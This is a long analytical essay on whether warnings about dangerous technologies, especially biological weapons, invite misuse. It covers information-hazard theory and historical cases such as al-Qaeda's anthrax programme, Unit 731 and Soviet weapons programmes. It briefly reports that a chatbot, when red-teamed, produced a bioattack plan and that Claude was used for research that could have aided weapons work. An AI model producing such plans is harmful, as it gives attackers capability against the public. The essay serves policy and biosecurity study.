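# Does publicising dangerous technologies make their misuse more likely? The debate over weapons and superintelligence

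## What publicising a danger means and how it could lead to misuse

Publicising a dangerous technology means telling a wide audience that it exists, what it could do or how it works. Misuse here means deliberately using the technology to cause serious harm. Scientists, officials, campaigners, journalists and companies publicise dangers ranging from biological weapons and armed drones to superintelligence, AI that would far exceed the best humans in nearly every field. Most of them want protection, such as money for defences, a law, a treaty or a halt to a line of research. But they cannot choose who hears their warnings, which also reach rival states, rival companies and people inclined to misuse the technology.

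Specialists disagree about whether publicity makes misuse more likely. Some fear that discussing a weapon gives the idea to people who would never have thought of it, or makes its use seem normal. Others fear that silence keeps people from preparing for a danger. Both views appear in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, a set of interviews with people who work on biosecurity, the prevention of biological attacks and accidents. One interviewee thought that broad public discussion could increase the risk and that biosecurity should never become a mass movement. Another thought secrecy was counterproductive whenever the remedy requires political action and money, because governments cannot fix a weakness they do not know about.

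Many people want to warn about a danger without inspiring someone to cause it. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test a chatbot, told The New York Times in 2026 that the chatbot had laid out a plan for a biological attack, but he asked the newspaper to withhold the pathogen's name and other details for fear of inspiring an attack, according to La Nación's *Bots de IA le explicaron a científicos cómo fabricar armas biológicas*, a Spanish version of the story. In June 2026 scientists and AI executives signed an open letter calling for stricter controls on the manufacture of synthetic DNA, according to Enikos' *New York Times*, a Greek account of an analysis in that newspaper. In September Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, pointed to viruses that scientists had made with AI and called for layered defences before the capability matured.

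### Three messages in a warning

A warning can convey that something is possible, that it is powerful or easy, and how to do it. A speaker can often convey one of these without the others, and each has its own risk. The usual vocabulary for these risks comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Institutions still use this definition. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) adopts it for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and proposes that reviewers score the probability and impact of misuse before deciding what to publish.

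Publicising that something is possible can create what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, a risk from a general idea even without the details. In his example, the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb might be enough for a well-prepared developer to work out the rest. A successful demonstration adds to the risk by removing doubt about whether years of effort could succeed.

Saying that something is powerful or easy can create an attention hazard, the risk of drawing notice to a potent idea that is already public. Instructions create a data hazard, a risk from specific technical details such as a blueprint or the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, writing on an effective altruism forum, make much the same distinction between giving an attacker a new idea and giving an attacker who already has the idea the means to carry it out.

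A disclosure can fall anywhere between an idea and full instructions. For software, *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) sets out a scale from a mere idea, through increasingly detailed papers, to trained models, source code and finally a ready-made product. The less researchers share, the more skill an outsider needs to reproduce the work.

Two further hazards on Bostrom's list concern how information is presented. A template hazard arises when people imitate a model, such as a bad role model, sometimes without meaning to. A news profile of a successful attacker could provide such a model even if it left out every technical detail. An evocation hazard arises when a vivid account can stir states of mind that a dry account of the same event would not, so two articles with the same facts may carry different risks.

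Bostrom's definition covers only true information, so it leaves out part of what worries people about publicity. An exaggerated claim that anyone could build some weapon in a garage is false, but it could still tempt an attacker.

### How public concern can narrow an attacker's search

Bostrom argues that repeating an idea can do harm even if anyone could look it up, because attackers have countless methods to search through for the one that best suits their purpose. When specialists focus their public concern on a few especially potent methods, they do part of that search for them. If defenders talk mostly about viruses, for instance, an adversary may infer that viruses are more promising than explosives or chemicals.

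A made-up case shows how large the effect could be. Suppose an attacker has time to look into five of a hundred methods, only one of which would work. Choosing at random, the attacker has a one in twenty chance of finding it. If specialists publish a list of the ten methods that worry them most, and the right one is among them, the chance rises to one in two for an attacker who chooses from the list. This is true even though the list contains no instructions and every method on it was already public.

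The argument only works if the list is good. Bostrom accepts this, and adds that the better defenders become at identifying their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy. A poor list could instead send attackers down dead ends. One specialist who spoke to 80,000 Hours complained of colleagues who tell exciting stories about exotic biological weapons, when a real attempt would be slow, expensive and likely to end in arrest. The specialist thought the stories still do damage because they attract dangerous people, even if those people then make no progress. The specialist proposed talking more about the obstacles.

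Another interviewee doubted that general warnings help attackers much, because adversaries able to exploit advanced biotechnology can read the scientific literature, and those who lack the skill could do little with a new idea. This is a fair point about both groups, but it leaves out people who could carry out an attack and have not thought of it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argue that the risk depends on who the likely attackers are. If they are few and sophisticated, they probably know the easy ideas already, and defenders lose little by sharing them. If they are numerous and unsophisticated, many would not come up with even an easy idea on their own. The technology also matters. The same paper notes that someone with perfect knowledge of nuclear weapons would still need the resources of a state to build one, whereas a single person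 could exploit a flaw in banking software.

Suppression is also risky. Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to stop discussion often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the idea is valuable and invest more in it. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues add that a late public quarrel over whether to release a finding draws attention to it and shows attackers which approaches the experts fear. Restraint probably works best before outsiders know there is something to withhold.

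Bostrom set out to catalogue the harms that knowledge can cause, without estimating how common they are or weighing them against its benefits. He thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as if it did not exist, rather than keep quiet, because ignorance has its own, often greater, dangers.

### Four steps from publicity to harm

For publicity to end in harm, someone must notice the option, choose it, obtain the means and succeed against the defences. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, traced a similar path for AI that imitates voices and faces, from awareness through deployment to sustained use. For one potential attacker, the probability of harm is the product of four probabilities:

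P(harm) = P(notices) × P(chooses, having noticed) × P(obtains the means, having chosen) × P(succeeds, having the means)

Adding this up over everyone who might attack gives the expected number of successful attacks. Because the terms multiply, a warning that doubles the number of people who notice a weapon does no net harm if it also halves each person's chance of getting through the remaining steps. A warning that triples the number who notice reduces the danger only if it cuts that chance to less than a third of what it was.

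Publicity mostly raises the chance of noticing. It can lower it only indirectly, by occupying attackers with something less effective.

Publicity could make people more or less likely to choose a weapon. Praise for its power makes it more attractive, and Ovadya and Whittlestone point out that authoritative praise can also help someone in a criminal or military organisation persuade a superior to fund an idea. An honest account of cost, failure and the likelihood of capture should put people off. Publicity may also change what people regard as acceptable. Bostrom calls this a norm hazard, the risk that information upsets the shared expectations on which a good norm depends. If people believe everyone else is preparing to use a weapon, they have less reason to hold back.

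Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, models individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic, and estimates how many people would try. Among people with doctorates in laboratory biology who could make such a virus, Righetti estimates that about 0.3 in a million would attempt it in a given year. For people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, the estimate is 0.03 in a million, or 0.06 if AI coaches them through the laboratory work and the planning. In the model, willingness rises with ability. Because these numbers are so small, publicity could increase the total considerably by inspiring only a handful of capable people.

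Technical details help an attacker obtain what an attack requires, but publicity can also lead suppliers to guard it. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, need to know which sequences to refuse. According to one of 80,000 Hours' interviewees, the American government withholds some of the sequences it considers dangerous from these companies because it regards the list itself as hazardous, so the people who screen orders may miss some they should stop.

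Publicising a danger may expose a gap in defences or bring the money and attention needed to close it. The effect depends largely on whether attackers or defenders can act on the news sooner. An attacker can learn of an option on the day of the announcement, but developing a vaccine or passing a new law takes much longer, so the same warning could raise the danger for some years and lower it afterwards.

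The number of difficult steps also affects which attackers matter most. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models biological risk as a chain of steps that an actor must complete, with powerful actors more likely to succeed at each one. Someone with a one-in-ten chance at each step would complete two steps once in a hundred attempts, but four steps only once in ten thousand. Powerful actors are therefore the most likely source of an attack in the model, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, however, weak actors quickly become the more likely source. A warning that was safe to publish when only states could act on it may therefore become unsafe if fewer steps are needed later.

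Attackers are a small part of the audience. States look for signs of what their rivals are building. Companies may see a warning about a powerful technology as an opportunity, and Crawford and colleagues give investment in AI as the best example of a field where attention and funding could become the danger. They also worry about careless people, who mean no harm but take up a risky idea without the caution of the person who first described it. The audience also includes defenders and voters. Crawford and colleagues fear that if the public does not know about a risk, politicians will not pay for protection against it.

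Several of the biosecurity specialists try to speak to these audiences separately. One gives detailed facts to national security officials and more general accounts to fellow specialists, and may not mention deliberate misuse to the public. This avoids much of the risk when a few informed people can fix the problem, but it works less well when they won't act without outside pressure. Ovadya and Whittlestone noticed this conflict in the case of voice cloning. Researchers could limit the attention hazard by being careful with journalists, but telephone and internet companies might not build protections until the public was worried.

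### Why the evidence is hard to read

Attackers rarely record what gave them the idea. Al-Qaeda is an exception, and Lewis and colleagues trace its biological programme to American concern about bioterrorism. Without such a record, an attack that follows publicity doesn't show that the publicity caused it. Warnings and misuse also usually share a cause. A technology attracts warnings because it is becoming cheaper and more capable, and the same progress would lead to more misuse even without the warnings.

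Success is even harder to observe. If researchers keep a dangerous idea to themselves and nobody else thinks of it, there is no event to count. Hagendorff remarks that research on the subject is difficult because so little can be known about what stays out of public view. Similarly, if a warning leads to a defence that deters an attack, the result looks the same as if no one had planned one. To judge either policy, an investigator would have to estimate what would have happened under the other. Secrecy also makes bad judgement harder to correct. One interviewee suspected that colleagues who restrict information were making severe mistakes in their reasoning, but could not identify the mistakes without seeing that reasoning.

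There are also too few cases involving the worst weapons to measure the effect of publicity. Righetti describes biological terrorism as historically very rare and the data on terrorism as sparse, so estimates rely heavily on judgement. Before allowing for AI assistance, Righetti put the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker at 0.15% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. The top of that range is seventy times the bottom, so even if publicity doubled or halved the risk, the result would still fall within it. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model and reached a similar median of 0.1%, with a range about as wide.

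AI companies can see what people ask their systems, which gives them a kind of evidence that earlier investigators lacked. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used the chatbot Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, disclosed the cases in September 2026. Such logs can reveal an interest that never led to an attack. They are weaker evidence of where the interest came from, since users don't need to tell a chatbot what prompted their questions.

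## Did American warnings draw al-Qaeda to biological weapons?

On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy in al-Qaeda, wrote to Muhammad Atef, the head of its military committee, about a book he had mostly read. He said that the enemy had started thinking about "these weapons" before the First World War. Al-Qaeda, he wrote, had become aware of them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that people could make them "simply with easily available materials".

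René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna reproduced much of the message in a 2009 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the American military academy. Zawahiri also wrote that the weapons were as destructive as nuclear ones, that a germ attack often goes unnoticed for days and that defence is very difficult. He thought using a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way to begin, and he asked Atef to find someone who could obtain more reading material. According to History News Network's *Al Qaeda at the Office* (2004), the material he wanted included journal articles from the mid-twentieth century and books from 1921, 1949 and 1964.

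Alan Cullison, a reporter for The Wall Street Journal, found the message by luck. He needed to replace a computer and bought two second-hand ones in Kabul for $1,100. According to ArtsJournal's (2004) summary of his account, thieves had taken them from al-Qaeda's central office on 12 November 2001, the night before the city fell to the Northern Alliance. The desktop, which Zawahiri had used more than anyone else, held nearly a thousand text documents going back to 1997. American officials confirmed that the files were authentic, according to Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*.

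The remark is better evidence than a public statement would be, because Zawahiri was writing privately to his colleague Atef and had no reason to flatter or frighten Americans. He did have a reason to make the weapons sound promising, since he wanted Atef's help and the enemy's fear of them was a good argument for pursuing them. But he had nothing obvious to gain by falsely admitting that al-Qaeda had been slow to notice them.

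### Cohen's bag of sugar

One candidate for "the enemy" is William Cohen, then the American defence secretary. On 16 November 1997 he appeared on ABC television with a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's people. Milton Leitenberg, an arms control specialist at the University of Maryland, linked Zawahiri's remark to this broadcast in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005), a monograph published by the US Army War College. He called Cohen's prediction greatly exaggerated.

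He regarded the broadcast as part of a "sales campaign" for bioterrorism, in which officials, experts and journalists kept repeating that an attack was a matter of when, not whether. *Terrorists and biological weapons* (Wright, 2006) collects several versions of the phrase. A former head of product development in the American germ warfare programme used it in July 1995, the staff of a Senate subcommittee in March 1996, and a state health official on national television in February 1998. According to Wright, few people in Washington connected terrorists with biological weapons when the Cold War ended. The connection became accepted wisdom under President Clinton, although specialists inside and outside his administration disputed it.

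Part of Leitenberg's complaint was that predicted death tolls were inflated. In 1997 Richard Danzig, later Secretary of the Navy, wrote with a colleague that a kilogram of anthrax could kill hundreds of thousands of people in a city. Leitenberg estimated that 50 kilograms would kill anywhere between zero and 95,000, depending on the quality of the material, the weather and many other factors. The historical record was also less alarming than the warnings. Wright cites a survey of 269 alleged uses of biological agents in the twentieth century, which found only 27 substantiated cases in which a terrorist group had even expressed interest in such agents, and only five of use or attempted use. Leitenberg concluded that the inflated predictions were not only wrong but harmful, because they aroused interest in the wrong audiences.

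Leitenberg's evidence for the link to Cohen is thin. His note cites a personal communication from an unnamed person and a page of his own 2004 book, so readers cannot tell who made the connection or how that person knew. Pita and Gunaratna, who cite Leitenberg for the link, say only that the enemy was "possibly" Cohen in their Combating Terrorism Center article. They also mention an allegation from the 2004 book that a photograph of Cohen with the sugar was found in Afghanistan. If that is true, somebody there had noticed the broadcast, but it would not show that the broadcast started a weapons programme seventeen months later.

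Zawahiri wrote that the enemy had voiced its concern repeatedly, which fits a series of warnings better than a single television appearance. Cohen alone gave many such warnings. The military news service DVIDS reported that, at a Pentagon press conference on 25 November 1997, he was pleased that people now knew a tiny amount of anthrax could kill them in five days. In 1998 he told television documentary makers, in Frontline's *William S. Cohen*, that a biological weapon did not cost much to develop and that the West's vulnerability to one was its Achilles heel.

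He spoke so openly partly because he wanted citizens to report suspicious activity and because his department was training emergency workers in about 120 cities. The transcript in the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1997) shows that in November 1997 he was also trying to rally support against Iraq, which was deceiving United Nations weapons inspectors. If Zawahiri was listening, he heard an argument about Iraq rather than al-Qaeda.

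It is also uncertain which weapons Zawahiri meant. When Leitenberg quotes the sentence, he inserts "biological weapons" in brackets. Peter Bergen, a journalist who has written several books on al-Qaeda, inserts "chemical and biological" in the version that 911plus reproduces. Bergen's reading seems safer, since Zawahiri and Atef went on to try both kinds. If it is right, a broadcast about anthrax would explain only part of their interest. The more general claim, that American alarm caught al-Qaeda's attention, depends on Zawahiri's own words, so these doubts about Cohen do not affect it.

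### A small programme and an alarming assessment

Zawahiri and Atef started work in May 1999 under the code name al-Zabadi ("yogurt"), with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. One early project was an attempt to make a nerve agent, and Leitenberg reports that after several months Zawahiri considered it "wasted effort and money". The Combating Terrorism Center's *Midhat Mursi al-Sayyid ‘Umar* (2011), a profile of the bomb-maker who ran al-Zabadi, describes it as a chemical weapons programme.

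The search for a specialist in biology led to Rauf Ahmed, a microbiologist at a Pakistani government research council. He travelled to Europe in 1999, visited a high-security laboratory, apparently in Britain, and wrote to Zawahiri about his limited progress. He had failed to obtain a disease-causing strain of anthrax or vaccines for the people who would work with it, and he complained about money. According to Leitenberg, he was also unwilling to do the laboratory work himself. Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000.

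His successor, Yazid Sufaat, was a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree from a Californian university. Al-Qaeda found him through an allied group in South-East Asia. He worked near Kandahar for several months in 2001 until the American invasion forced him to leave, and Malaysian police arrested him that December. An associate later told interrogators that Sufaat had never found a suitable strain either. In February 2002 the American commander in Afghanistan said that his forces had examined more than 110 sites. They had found that al-Qaeda wanted chemical and biological weapons, he said, but had seen no sign that it had been able to make any.

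A presidential commission on American intelligence came to a more worrying conclusion in March 2005. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of al-Qaeda in Afghanistan describes a biological programme that was extensive, well organised and further along than analysts had believed before the war. It had operated for two years at several sites, two of which had commercial equipment and trained staff. Some intelligence reports indicated that the group had isolated cultures of a dangerous organism, which the commission called Agent X, and had the equipment for limited production, but the commission said serious questions remained about the reports' reliability. It also found that analysts had been right before the war to think al-Qaeda had little ability to cause mass casualties with such weapons.

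Leitenberg was sceptical of the commission's claims. He had obtained the declassified papers from Kandahar and found nothing in them to suggest that anyone had isolated Agent X, which he thought was almost certainly anthrax. When he asked a member of the commission whether its claims deserved more trust than the earlier ones about Iraq's biological weapons, the member said they did not. Leitenberg could not read the classified reports, so he could not rule out that they contained better evidence. But the commission's own reservations are strong enough that its account of the cultures should be treated as only a possibility.

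Even on Leitenberg's view, the warnings may have done harm that American officials could not see. An official told the commission that the intelligence agencies had entirely missed the size of the Agent X programme and might still not have understood it if American forces had not found a few papers in Afghanistan. Someone judging whether a public warning will attract attackers would normally hope to notice if it did, but the agencies learned most of what they knew from the war there.

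### What al-Qaeda already wanted

Zawahiri's remark cannot fully explain how the interest began. Al-Qaeda had a committee for weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s, according to the Combating Terrorism Center article, and in 1998 bin Laden declared it a religious duty to acquire such weapons. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, writes that the group paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan during the 1990s. Bergen (2026), in CTC Sentinel, thinks the purchase was very likely radioactive waste. Either way, al-Qaeda already knew that mass killing was possible and was prepared to spend hundreds of times the yogurt budget on a nuclear weapon.

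Other evidence suggests that al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons began earlier. The WMD Commission mentions information from the late 1990s that al-Qaeda members had trained in crude ways of producing toxins. Leitenberg himself dates the group's biological efforts from 1997 or 1998, which leaves little time for Cohen's broadcast to have started them. That date is also hard to reconcile with Zawahiri's account of a late discovery. Perhaps the members who had taken such courses and the leaders who planned strategy knew different things.

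Warnings could still have influenced which weapon the leaders chose. An organisation that wants to cause mass destruction has to decide which weapons to look into, and by the late 1990s al-Qaeda's main enemy was saying on television which weapon it feared most and how little that weapon cost. Such statements could narrow an attacker's search in the way Bostrom described. Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda’s WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* offers two other explanations: the leaders turned to biology out of frustration with a stagnant nuclear programme, or they wanted other weapons for their particular advantages. The first explanation would fit well with publicity having had an influence, because people whose first plan has stalled are more likely to notice talk of an easier one.

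It is hard to know whether al-Qaeda would have pursued biological weapons without the American warnings. Zawahiri read English and French and was working through foreign medical journals and old books about germ warfare, so he probably could have found the idea on his own. If so, the warnings made the programme start earlier. Nobody can say how much earlier, but a delay of even two and a half years would have pushed its start past the invasion of Afghanistan.

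### Aum Shinrikyo as a precedent

George Tenet, who directed the CIA from 1997 to 2004, gave a different origin for al-Qaeda's interest. Pita and Gunaratna cite his memoir, in which he wrote that al-Qaeda turned to weapons of mass destruction after Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The attack killed 13 people and made news around the world. It showed anyone with similar aims that a private group could make a nerve agent and use it in a capital city.

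Aum's record would have discouraged anyone who looked at it more closely. The cult had tens of thousands of followers, recruited trained scientists and had access to hundreds of millions of dollars. Yet when it tried to use anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, it had only a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody fell ill. Bergen takes Aum as evidence that even rich and educated terrorists find weapons of mass destruction very hard to build. American officials usually drew the opposite lesson. Wright notes that people who regarded biological terrorism as an obvious threat often cited Aum as a precedent.

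Many of the warnings were about the attack, so it is nearly impossible to separate the effects of the two. For example, when Cohen released a Pentagon report on the spread of unconventional weapons in November 1997, the announcement, *Defense Department Report on Proliferation* (Department of Defense, 1997), drew attention to the cult's efforts. Zawahiri's wording points to the warnings rather than the attack, since he wrote about the enemy's concern and did not mention Japan in the passages Cullison published. Tenet had access to far more intelligence than one message, but he was a senior official of the government whose warnings were in question.

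Journalists would have covered the subway attack whatever Cohen said, and al-Qaeda would have heard about it. American officials could have withheld only their own commentary, in particular the claim that others could easily do the same or worse.

### Exaggeration and accurate warning

The claim that biological weapons are easy to produce, which Zawahiri attributed to the enemy, was the least accurate part of the message. Leitenberg lists five requirements for producing such a weapon, and al-Qaeda probably never met the first, which is to obtain the right strain. If its leaders believed what they heard about simple production and available materials, that would help explain why they set aside a few thousand dollars and expected results.

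So the exaggeration may have done some good by sending the group down a dead end. In terms of the four steps from publicity to harm, it made al-Qaeda more likely to notice and choose biological weapons but no more able to obtain them. The benefit was small, though. The programme cost so little that it can hardly have taken much from al-Qaeda's ordinary operations, and the group carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001 while the programme was under way. A false belief that such weapons are easy to make also tends to correct itself, and Zawahiri's interest outlasted any such belief. He was looking for a specialist from the start, and by June 1999 he was insisting that the group search educational institutions for qualified people. He then replaced a recruit who disappointed him and set up a laboratory.

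An accurate warning would have described both the weapons' potential and the difficulty of realising it. Leitenberg names three specialists who gave such warnings at the time: David Franz, then deputy commander of the army's biodefence laboratory; John Lauder, an adviser at the CIA; and Steven Block, who chaired a Pentagon study of biological weapons. Their accounts of the obstacles ought to have put some people off, and would have been just as useful to officials deciding how to prepare. Zawahiri left no record of having heard them, so how he would have reacted is a guess.

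Biological weapons would still have had some appeal for al-Qaeda if the warnings had been accurate. Their destructive power, the delay before anyone notices an attack and the difficulty of defence also impressed Zawahiri. He credited these points to the book he had been reading, which Leitenberg guesses was a 1973 volume from a Swedish peace research institute. An honest account of why a country should prepare for a biological attack would have to include some of them.

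People also disagreed about what an accurate warning was. Cole (2005), reviewing Leitenberg's earlier book *The problem of biological weapons*, objected that some attacks had been simple. In 1984 members of the Rajneesh cult contaminated restaurant food in Oregon with salmonella and made more than 750 people ill, though none died. Cole also cited the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The letters are now a weaker example, because the FBI later concluded that a scientist in the government's own biological defence research had sent them. They showed what an expert with access to a secure laboratory could do, so they aren't evidence that easily available materials are enough. The Oregon case is a fair objection to the claim that all biological attacks are hard, but it doesn't support predictions of hundreds of thousands of deaths.

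Alan Pearson, who reviewed the same book in *Bioweapons* (Issues in Science and Technology), accepted more of the argument. He called it irresponsible to proclaim that catastrophic bioterrorism was inevitable, partly because such talk promotes "malevolent interest" in the weapons. He also thought that Leitenberg had said too little about how advances in biology could help terrorists later, and that a serious attack might be more likely than Leitenberg believed. These positions are compatible, because officials could have prepared for a low but rising risk without publicly describing the weapons as cheap and simple.

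The exaggeration continued after al-Qaeda lost its laboratory. In January 2003 the British police arrested a group in London who had instructions for making ricin, a plant poison. A quick field test suggested that they had made some. Within two days government scientists did better tests and found no ricin, but a member of staff mistakenly told the police that they had found it. Leitenberg found that a United Nations report two years later still cited the false result as evidence that terrorists had come close to a biological attack. Such a report misleads defenders about what to prepare for and would-be poisoners about what others have achieved.

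Years of warnings may have made laboratories warier of strangers asking for anthrax, but this is a guess, and the Pentagon's own record gives it little support. Congressional investigators found that between October 1999, when Cohen was still defense secretary, and March 2003, the Defense Department sold surplus laboratory equipment that could be used to produce biological agents, and that middlemen resold some of it abroad.

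### The reading in 2026

Analysts still disagree about how close al-Qaeda came to having a biological weapon. Harmouch writes that Rauf and Sufaat obtained anthrax strains and that only the invasion stopped them. This conflicts with Rauf's letters and with the account Sufaat's associate gave interrogators. Harmouch also reports that Sufaat told al-Qaeda's leaders his anthrax work had succeeded, but someone in his position had a strong motive to claim success. Bergen, by contrast, describes 25 years of hype in which terrorists produced only crude weapons that killed few people.

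How much harm the American warnings could have done depends on what stopped al-Qaeda. If it was technical difficulty, as Bergen believes, a warning that attracted the group's attention had limited consequences. If it was military pressure, as Harmouch believes, the same warning could have contributed to a disaster had the United States left Afghanistan alone. The evidence on the missing strain favours Bergen for the period up to 2001, although Sufaat had worked for only a few months when he had to leave.

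Al-Qaeda's interest no longer depends on American warnings, if it ever did. Harmouch describes publications between 2022 and 2025 in which senior figures urged followers to acquire weapons of mass destruction, mostly for retaliation and deterrence. One cited American use of depleted uranium in Iraq, and Saif al-Adel, the group's de facto leader, wrote in 2023 that only such weapons could deter its enemies. The group also remarked on the economic and social damage done by COVID-19, which no official could have kept secret.

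The obstacles that stopped Rauf and Sufaat may not last. Bergen expects AI and synthetic biology to help terrorists create pathogens in ways earlier militants could not. Bergen also notes that making new viruses still requires special laboratories and that terrorists usually prefer guns and vehicles. As the work becomes easier, a claim like the one Zawahiri remembered becomes more accurate, and a group that acts on it is less likely to waste its money.

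## States that read bans, silence and deception as signs of a weapon's value

A government can devote thousands of staff and decades of funding to a weapon, far more than al-Qaeda could, so one government's interest may matter more than that of many small groups. Governments also study each other for unintended clues about a weapon's value. In the twentieth century they may have found such clues in a treaty, gaps in scientific journals, a rival's lies and a physicist's radio talk.

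### Ishii and the Geneva Protocol

On 17 June 1925 diplomats in Geneva signed a protocol against using poison gas in war. They extended the ban to "bacteriological methods of warfare", although hardly anyone was working on them. When the Soviet Union set up a biological weapons programme in 1928, no other country had one, except possibly France, according to slides on a book by Leitenberg from his University of Maryland research centre, CISSM (2013).

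Ishii Shiro was a Japanese army doctor who went on to lead his country's biological weapons programme. According to a well-known story, the ban convinced him that such weapons were worth having. Tsuneishi (2005) repeats the story in *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program*, but introduces it with "It is said" and cites no letter, memo or witness.

The surviving records don't settle the matter. The oldest official document that Tsuneishi knew of on Unit 731, Ishii's main unit, is a memo from April 1936, eleven years after the Protocol. The Japanese authorities destroyed many of the programme's papers after the surrender. The story probably began as hearsay or as somebody's recollection, perhaps Ishii's own. If Ishii told it after the war, he had a motive. American officials were offering immunity from prosecution in exchange for his unit's findings, and the story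 made him appear to have been responding to a danger that the great powers had already recognised.

Other accounts explain Ishii's interest without the treaty. In the late 1920s he came to believe that germs offered Japan a cheap and effective battlefield weapon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Faustian Deals, ‘Factories of Death’ in WWII*, which draws on a book by the historian Sheldon Harris. *Japanese Medical Atrocities in World War II* adds that influential ultra-nationalist officers also favoured the research. The treaty could still have played a part, since the ban could have caught Ishii's attention and the low cost could have persuaded him.

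The Soviet leadership ordered its own programme in the year the Protocol came into force, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the ban prompted it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces the programme to the epidemics that had devastated Russian armies and to those armies' experience of German gas.

The Protocol also left governments free to prepare. Zanders (2025) explains in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that it prohibited using the weapons but not developing, producing or stockpiling them, and that it allowed a state to retaliate in kind if another party broke the agreement. In 1938 the Soviet defence minister said publicly that his country still adhered to the ban and was "fully prepared" to use the weapons against an enemy who used them first. Ishii could likewise work on them for years without violating the Protocol.

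He spent two years visiting American and European research facilities, opened a laboratory in Tokyo in 1932 and began experimenting on people in Manchuria in 1933. By the end of 1939 his network had 10,045 staff. Harris, in *Japanese Biomedical Experimentation During the World-War-II Era*, estimates that it spent about $90 million a year, in 1998 prices, on human biological warfare research. Specialists widely accept that the experimenters killed 3,000 people at their main site.

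However, the weapons disappointed the army. A plague attack on the Chinese city of Ningbo in 1940 killed 106 people. In 1942 more than 10,000 Japanese soldiers fell ill after entering an area that their own side had attacked, and over 1,700 of them died. The general staff then lost confidence in biological weapons. Ishii had already told a superior in February 1941 that spreading disease deliberately was "not as easy as some people think, and as I once thought". If he had taken the ban as proof that the weapons were powerful, he was mistaken, because diplomats had banned them for fear of what they might do, before anyone had shown that they worked.

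Even if the story is true, it is a weak argument against bans. Zanders credits the Protocol with laying the foundations for the treaties of 1972 and 1993, which forbid countries even to possess biological and chemical weapons. Some diplomats at the time also thought secrecy was the greater danger. In 1921 Lord Robert Cecil, an architect of the League of Nations, proposed asking scientists to publish all their research on war gases. He argued that countries would be unlikely to use a weapon that all of them understood.

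### Flerov and the missing papers

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and asked the British military to keep the patent secret. After the discovery of fission in 1938, he urged other physicists to withhold their results so that Germany could not use them. Few listened at first, but by 1942 papers on fission had largely stopped appearing in Western journals.

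Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed the gap in recent foreign journals. He had discovered that uranium nuclei can split without an outside trigger. According to Scientific Russia's short biography, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons. He wrote to Stalin in 1942 to recommend that the Soviet Union resume its research and build a bomb. The army recalled him from the front in 1943, as intelligence confirmed the Western project.

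Western scientists could hardly have prevented this. To disguise their silence, they would have had to keep publishing plausible work on fission, which might have helped Germany. Fewer people notice silence than notice a public warning, because only those who follow the journals will see it, but they include the people best able to build the weapon.

Flerov was right, but Stalin's government already had better evidence. In the autumn of 1941, months before he wrote, Soviet agents in Britain had reported on work there towards a uranium bomb. The Wilson Center, an American research institute that publishes Cold War documents, credits both Soviet scientists and intelligence reports with prompting Stalin to start a small nuclear weapons programme in late 1942 or early 1943. It is therefore impossible to say how much Flerov's letter contributed, and the programme might well have begun without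 it.

Soviet officials had already heard that a bomb might be possible before Flerov contacted them. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, had urged a military nuclear programme that February, despite strong criticism of the idea from leading scientists in Moscow. Flerov could add a sign that scientists abroad disagreed with the critics. This differed from an idea hazard because officials already knew the idea, and the new information was that a rival took it seriously.

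Even the spies' reports did not persuade Stalin to commit fully to the bomb project. In September 1944 its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, was still pleading with the secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria, for more support. Stalin made the bomb an overriding priority only after the United States destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945. Proof that a bomb worked seems to have influenced him much more than years of clues that others were trying to build one.

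### A false story about an American germ programme

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. Since 1965, the FBI and the US Army had been feeding the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological research to mislead Soviet scientists. After the announcement, they used a double agent to falsely tell the Soviet Union that the United States was secretly continuing its programme.

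The National Security Council and the CIA learned of these messages only in early 1971, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, a statement Leitenberg (2014) submitted to a US congressional committee. The operation ended by mid-1971. It is unclear from the CISSM slides whether the Americans sent a last message to close it, or what any such message contained, so Soviet officials may never have received a correction.

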